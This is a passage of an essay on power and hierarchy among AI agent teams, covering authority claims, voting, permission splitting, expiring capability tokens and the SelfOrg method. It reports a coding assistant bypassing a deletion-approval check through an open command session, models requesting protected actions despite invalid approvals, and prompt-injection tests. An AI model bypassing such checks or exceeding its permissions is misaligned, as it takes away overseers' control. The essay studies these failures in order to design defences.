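Signs of authority can strongly affect language models too. *Who Speaks, Who Authorizes, Who Acts?* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) asked models whether to take an action, such as paying an expense, based on a claim that might be false. When the claim came with proof that its sender had delegated authority, Claude Sonnet 5 chose to act on false claims 33 to 42 percentage points more often. The increase for true claims was similar, so the proof made the model more compliant but no better at telling true claims from false ones. Proof of the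 sender's identity alone had no consistent effect across models.

The software can hide agents' names from other agents while keeping them in a log that only the operator reads. Agents may still recognise one another by writing style or by the files they mention. Hiding names can also cause problems in long projects, where agents often need to know whom to ask.

When agents write their first answers independently, the opening speaker can't influence the ideas the others come up with. In *Decision Protocols in Multi-Agent Large Language Model Conversations*, Kaesberg (2024) found that teams did better when each agent wrote its own solution before the discussion. The drawback is that every agent has to solve the whole problem. Kaesberg also found that longer discussions made results worse. Both findings come from Llama 3 models, which are now old.

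For some newer models, the answers given before a discussion largely determine the outcome. In *What Does Multi-Agent Debate Actually Change?* (Qian, 2026), committees of two or three models, including GPT-5.6 and Qwen3.8, answered 50 opinion questions independently and then debated them. Instructions to be friendly or hostile greatly changed how much agreement the members expressed, but their final choices matched their original ones in 92% to 97% of comparisons. Deference may therefore be a smaller problem in such committees than experiments with older models suggest. But a group whose members never change their minds gains little from discussion. Members may have more reason to change their minds when a question has a correct answer.

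A vote removes the need for one agent to make the final decision. Kaesberg's *Voting or Consensus?* (2025) found that voting worked better than requiring agreement on logic problems, but worse on knowledge questions. Voting rules can still favour one agent's proposal. Earlier work cited in the paper found that language models' votes depend on the order of the options, so each voter should see them in a different random order. In the paper's own tests, a team that reaches no decision within the allowed rounds uses the first agent's solution, which gives that agent an advantage in every deadlock.

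Designers can also tell agents to resist pressure. When Xu and colleagues instructed the strong agent to be less agreeable, the share of disagreements it won rose by 9.6 percentage points, even though it spoke last, and accuracy rose by 1.6 points. Giving the same instruction to the weak agents increased their influence but lowered accuracy by 2.4 points. Among equally able agents, giving the instruction to only one would create the inequality the designer wants to avoid.

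### Copying a permission and dividing it

In the terms of Chen, Jing and colleagues, copying a permission to more agents replicates it but does not separate it, because each agent can still act alone. In OpenCode, for example, the main agent can start several kinds of helper, including one meant only for exploring code. Each of these helpers can bring about the same 537 outcomes on its own as the main agent.

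Replication and separation solve different problems, as the table shows for three agents.

| Who can merge a change | Agents that can merge alone | Agents that can block a merge alone |
|---|---|---|
| Only A | A | A |
| Any one agent | All three | None |
| Any two agents together | None | None |
| All three together | None | All three |

Copying A's permission to B and C ends their dependence on A, which reduces hierarchy. But any of the three can then make a harmful change without asking the others. Requiring all three to agree prevents this but gives each agent a veto. Only the two-of-three rule prevents any one agent from acting alone or blocking the other two.

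If any two of three agents can approve a merge, the team can also keep working when one agent is busy. If each agent is independently available 80% of the time, the team can merge 89.6% of the time under this rule, compared with 80% if it depends on one particular agent and 51.2% if it needs all three. The drawback is that two agents have to review every change.

Copies of one model may provide less protection than agents whose mistakes are independent. If each of three agents wrongly approves 10% of faulty changes, at least two approve the same faulty change 2.8% of the time when their mistakes are independent, and 10% of the time when they always make the same mistakes. Zhu and colleagues make a related assumption, that honest signers do not approve unsupported claims, when they count how many signers an attacker must control to pass a false claim. Under that assumption, the number is one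 with a single-signer rule and two with a two-of-three rule.

The software has to enforce the approval rule. When claims had invalid approvals, Nemotron 3 and Llama 4 still requested the protected action in 52% and 54% of trials. The tool checked the approvals and blocked every request. It would not have blocked a false claim with valid signatures, because it could check only who had approved the claim.

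A rule also has to cover every way an agent can reach an outcome. Chen, Jing and colleagues found that Codex sends certain deletion commands for approval, but that its assistant can bypass this check by using a command session that is already open. The assistant can then delete files inside the project folder without approval, though a separate barrier still stops it from deleting files elsewhere.

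### Authority that expires

Temporary permissions prevent an agent from keeping control after the reason for it has gone. Suppose agent B lets agent A make the design decisions because A has more budget left. If the permission ends with the job, B can refuse to renew it once the budgets are equal. But if the software renews the permission automatically, A keeps control anyway.

*AgentCap* (Suresh and Gao, 2026) describes a system in which an agent requests permission before each use of a tool, and a program outside the model issues a signed token for a particular action and purpose. In a banking example, the token allows one payment and expires after 30 seconds. An agent can pass a token on, but not with a longer lifetime, a larger budget or a wider range of actions.

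Suresh and Gao tested whether the system stops prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. On the AgentDojo benchmark, the system reduced the success rate of attacks on GPT-5.4 from 33.2% to 0%. When there was no attack, it lowered task completion rates by 3.1 to 11.7 percentage points, depending on the model and benchmark. The experiments did not measure whether hierarchies formed among peers.

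*AgentCap* also shows how a safeguard can create a new ranking. Each agent starts with a trust score of 0.8, and the banking example requires at least 0.8 to make a payment. One refused request lowers the score to 0.56. Under the default settings, the agent then needs 79 normal actions to get back to 0.8, and until then it depends on its peers to make payments. A designer who wants equal agents should make recovery faster or use the score only for serious violations.

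Narrowing permissions at every handover has a similar side effect. In Muruaga (2026), *Bounded Agents*, a delegate receives only the permissions that both its delegator and its own role allow, and it inherits every restriction on combining them. A delegate therefore never has more authority than its delegator, so peers should get their basic permissions from the operator, not from one another. Muruaga's system lowered task completion by 8.6 and 13.9 percentage points in two versions of a test with attacks.

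Revoking a permission may not end an agent's control. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) describes a system that preserves access to a shared agent as long as one independent chain of authorisation remains valid. If B and C have both given A access to a database, A keeps that access after B withdraws permission. This prevents B from shutting out A against C's wishes, but B may wrongly think that A has lost access.

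Choosing an expiry time is also difficult, because a permission may outlast its task or expire before the task is done. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* warns that frequent renewal requests tire the people who approve them, who may then grant broad permission just to stop the requests. Ending a permission when its task ends avoids some of these problems, if the software can tell when the task has ended.

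### SelfOrg and temporary leaders

A team can also let influence change with each question. *Stochastic Self-Organization in Multi-Agent Systems* (Tastan, Horváth and Nandakumar, 2025) presents SelfOrg, a method that uses the agents' current answers to recalculate which agents should influence which others. It normally uses four agents.

1. Each agent answers the question alone.
2. A small separate model converts every answer into a vector, a list of numbers that is similar for texts with similar meanings.
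3. The software scores each agent by how closely its vector points in the same direction as the group's average.
4. An agent receives a peer's answer only if the two answers are similar enough and the peer has a higher score. By default, it receives at most two.
5. The agents revise their answers in turn, starting with the highest score. The software then recalculates the scores and may start another round, up to a maximum of three.
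6. The software selects the existing answer closest to an average that gives high-scoring agents more weight.

The score is

*ψₙ* = cos(*rₙ*, *r*avg)

where *rₙ* is agent *n*'s vector, *r*avg is the average, and the cosine is 1 when they point in the same direction. Tastan and colleagues use it as a quick approximation of the Shapley value. If two agents give the answer (1, 0) and a third gives (0, 1), the average is (0.67, 0.33). The two that agree score 0.89 and the third scores 0.45.

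SelfOrg rewards agreement, which helps if correct answers agree more often than wrong ones. Suppose an agent is right 40% of the time and otherwise gives one of six wrong answers, each 10% of the time. Two agents then agree on the right answer 16% of the time and on a wrong one 6% of the time. But if half of all answers contain the same mistake, two agents both make it 25% of the time, and SelfOrg will tend to spread it.

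The table gives average accuracy across seven or eight sets of questions. The single-agent column shows the better of two prompts.

| Model | Single agent | Best other team method | SelfOrg |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 1.5B | 41.2% | 37.8% | 45.1% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 68.5% | 67.3% | 70.2% |
| Qwen2.5 72B | 67.8% | 66.9% | 69.0% |

SelfOrg helped the weakest of the three models most, and all three are far behind current models. Even two rounds with four agents take eight model calls instead of one.

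SelfOrg keeps a hierarchy within each round, because answers pass only from higher-scoring agents to lower-scoring ones. But when the agents are copies of one model, the algorithm doesn't carry an agent's rank over to the next question. The hierarchy is therefore temporary unless one copy has a lasting advantage, such as better notes.

Rankings lasted longer when the agents were different models. In a team of four, the two strongest models, Qwen and Falcon, usually ranked highest and Llama and Mistral lower, even though each model had to earn its rank again on every question. The mixed team answered 66.1% of one set of algebra questions correctly, compared with 53.9% for a model chosen at random and 76.4% for Qwen alone.

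The scoring rule could also silence an agent that has information the others lack. In Anthropic's test with scattered facts, an agent that realised the shared facts were misleading would have disagreed with the majority, and SelfOrg would have given it a low score. SelfOrg controls only the exchange of answers, so it would not help B if A still held the only merge permission.

### The case for a named coordinator

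Removing formal hierarchy may only make the real one harder to see. The best-known version of this argument is *The Tyranny of Structurelessness*, an essay from the early 1970s by Jo Freeman, a political scientist and feminist activist, about women's groups that rejected formal leaders. She argued that no group stays without structure for long. Friends talk outside meetings, agree on what they want and become an informal elite. The group has no way to remove leaders it never chose, and its belief that everyone is equal makes their power hard to discuss.

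Some AI agents have fit her description. In the Minecraft experiment, other agents asked Ada's permission before acting, though nobody had appointed her. In the OpenAI incident, investigators had to use AI models to work out from more than a thousand transcripts who had directed whom. Tracing responsibility would have been much easier if one agent had formally coordinated the others and the software had recorded its decisions.

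A coordinator can also do work that the team needs and no other agent does. *Leadership as Coordination Control* (2026) draws on research on human teams, which found that capable members with clear tasks may not need a leader, and that a leader adds value only by providing a function the team lacks. Cursor's first team lacked such a function because none of its equal agents took responsibility for the whole project.

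Freeman's argument supports explicit rules more than a permanent leader, and a team can have detailed rules without one. She recommended that groups delegate specific tasks democratically, make the people who accept them answerable to the group, rotate the tasks, spread authority widely, and give everyone access to information and resources. Most of the remedies for AI teams follow the same principles.

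Records can make decisions traceable without a coordinator. *AgentCap*, for example, logs the agent, the request and the reason each time it grants or refuses permission. The title "coordinator" can even mislead an investigator, since a coordinator that approves everything it receives has little control over the result. But records do not fully replace a coordinator. When three agents approve a faulty change, each may have relied on the others to check it, and the log will not show which of them should have noticed the fault.

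Accountability also requires a person outside the team who can act on the record by correcting the instructions or withdrawing the permission. An agent that loses its role may not experience this as a penalty, and its replacement may be an identical copy that makes the same mistake. Naming one agent as responsible for a particular decision, for a limited time, lets the outside person know which agent to check first without giving that agent lasting control.

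### A five-agent coding team

Suppose five copies of one model, A to E, work for the same user and share 200 model calls a day. Together they write 20 changes a day, and A reviews and merges all of them at two calls each. A also does all the database work and opens every design discussion. The other four need A for every merge, so A's Shapley value is 4/5 and theirs are 1/20 each. A designer might use illustrative figures like these to compare the remedies.

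| Change | What it buys | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Let any agent merge a change that another agent wrote | Nobody depends on A, and every Shapley value becomes 1/5 | No extra calls, but more agents can approve a faulty change |
| Require a second reviewer for the five riskiest changes | The author and one reviewer can no longer put a risky change into the program | 10 calls a day, and some delay |
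| Rotate the database work and share the notes | A becomes replaceable | Up to 24 calls once, while four agents learn the work |
| Collect five anonymous design proposals before one daily vote | A no longer sets the terms of the discussion | 12 calls a day, at three per extra proposal |
| Name a different agent as coordinator each day, in random order | One agent is responsible for the day's release, but its authority expires | 6 calls a day to hand over the role |

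If the designer started with anonymous proposals, the other agents would still need A's approval to get their work merged. Changing the merge permission first removes that pressure and has almost no drawbacks. The operator keeps the right to change permissions, so no agent can undo the arrangement by locking out the rest.

A second review for all 20 changes would use 40 calls a day, a fifth of the budget. Limiting it to changes that affect stored data, passwords or the public release keeps most of the benefit with a quarter of the calls. The coordinator assigns tasks and decides when to publish, but it cannot merge its own changes or extend its term.

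The designer leaves out reserved budgets because the agents all work for one user and do not bargain over the result. Reserving ten calls for each agent would tie up a quarter of the budget for little benefit. Reserved budgets would be more useful if D and E worked for a different user, who might need a guarantee that A, B and C could not use up the calls.

Together, the changes in the table add 28 calls a day, or 14% of the budget, not counting the one-time work of learning the database. The designer should measure influence again after each change. If A's lead disappears once everyone can merge, the team can keep its database specialist and use the 28 calls for code.
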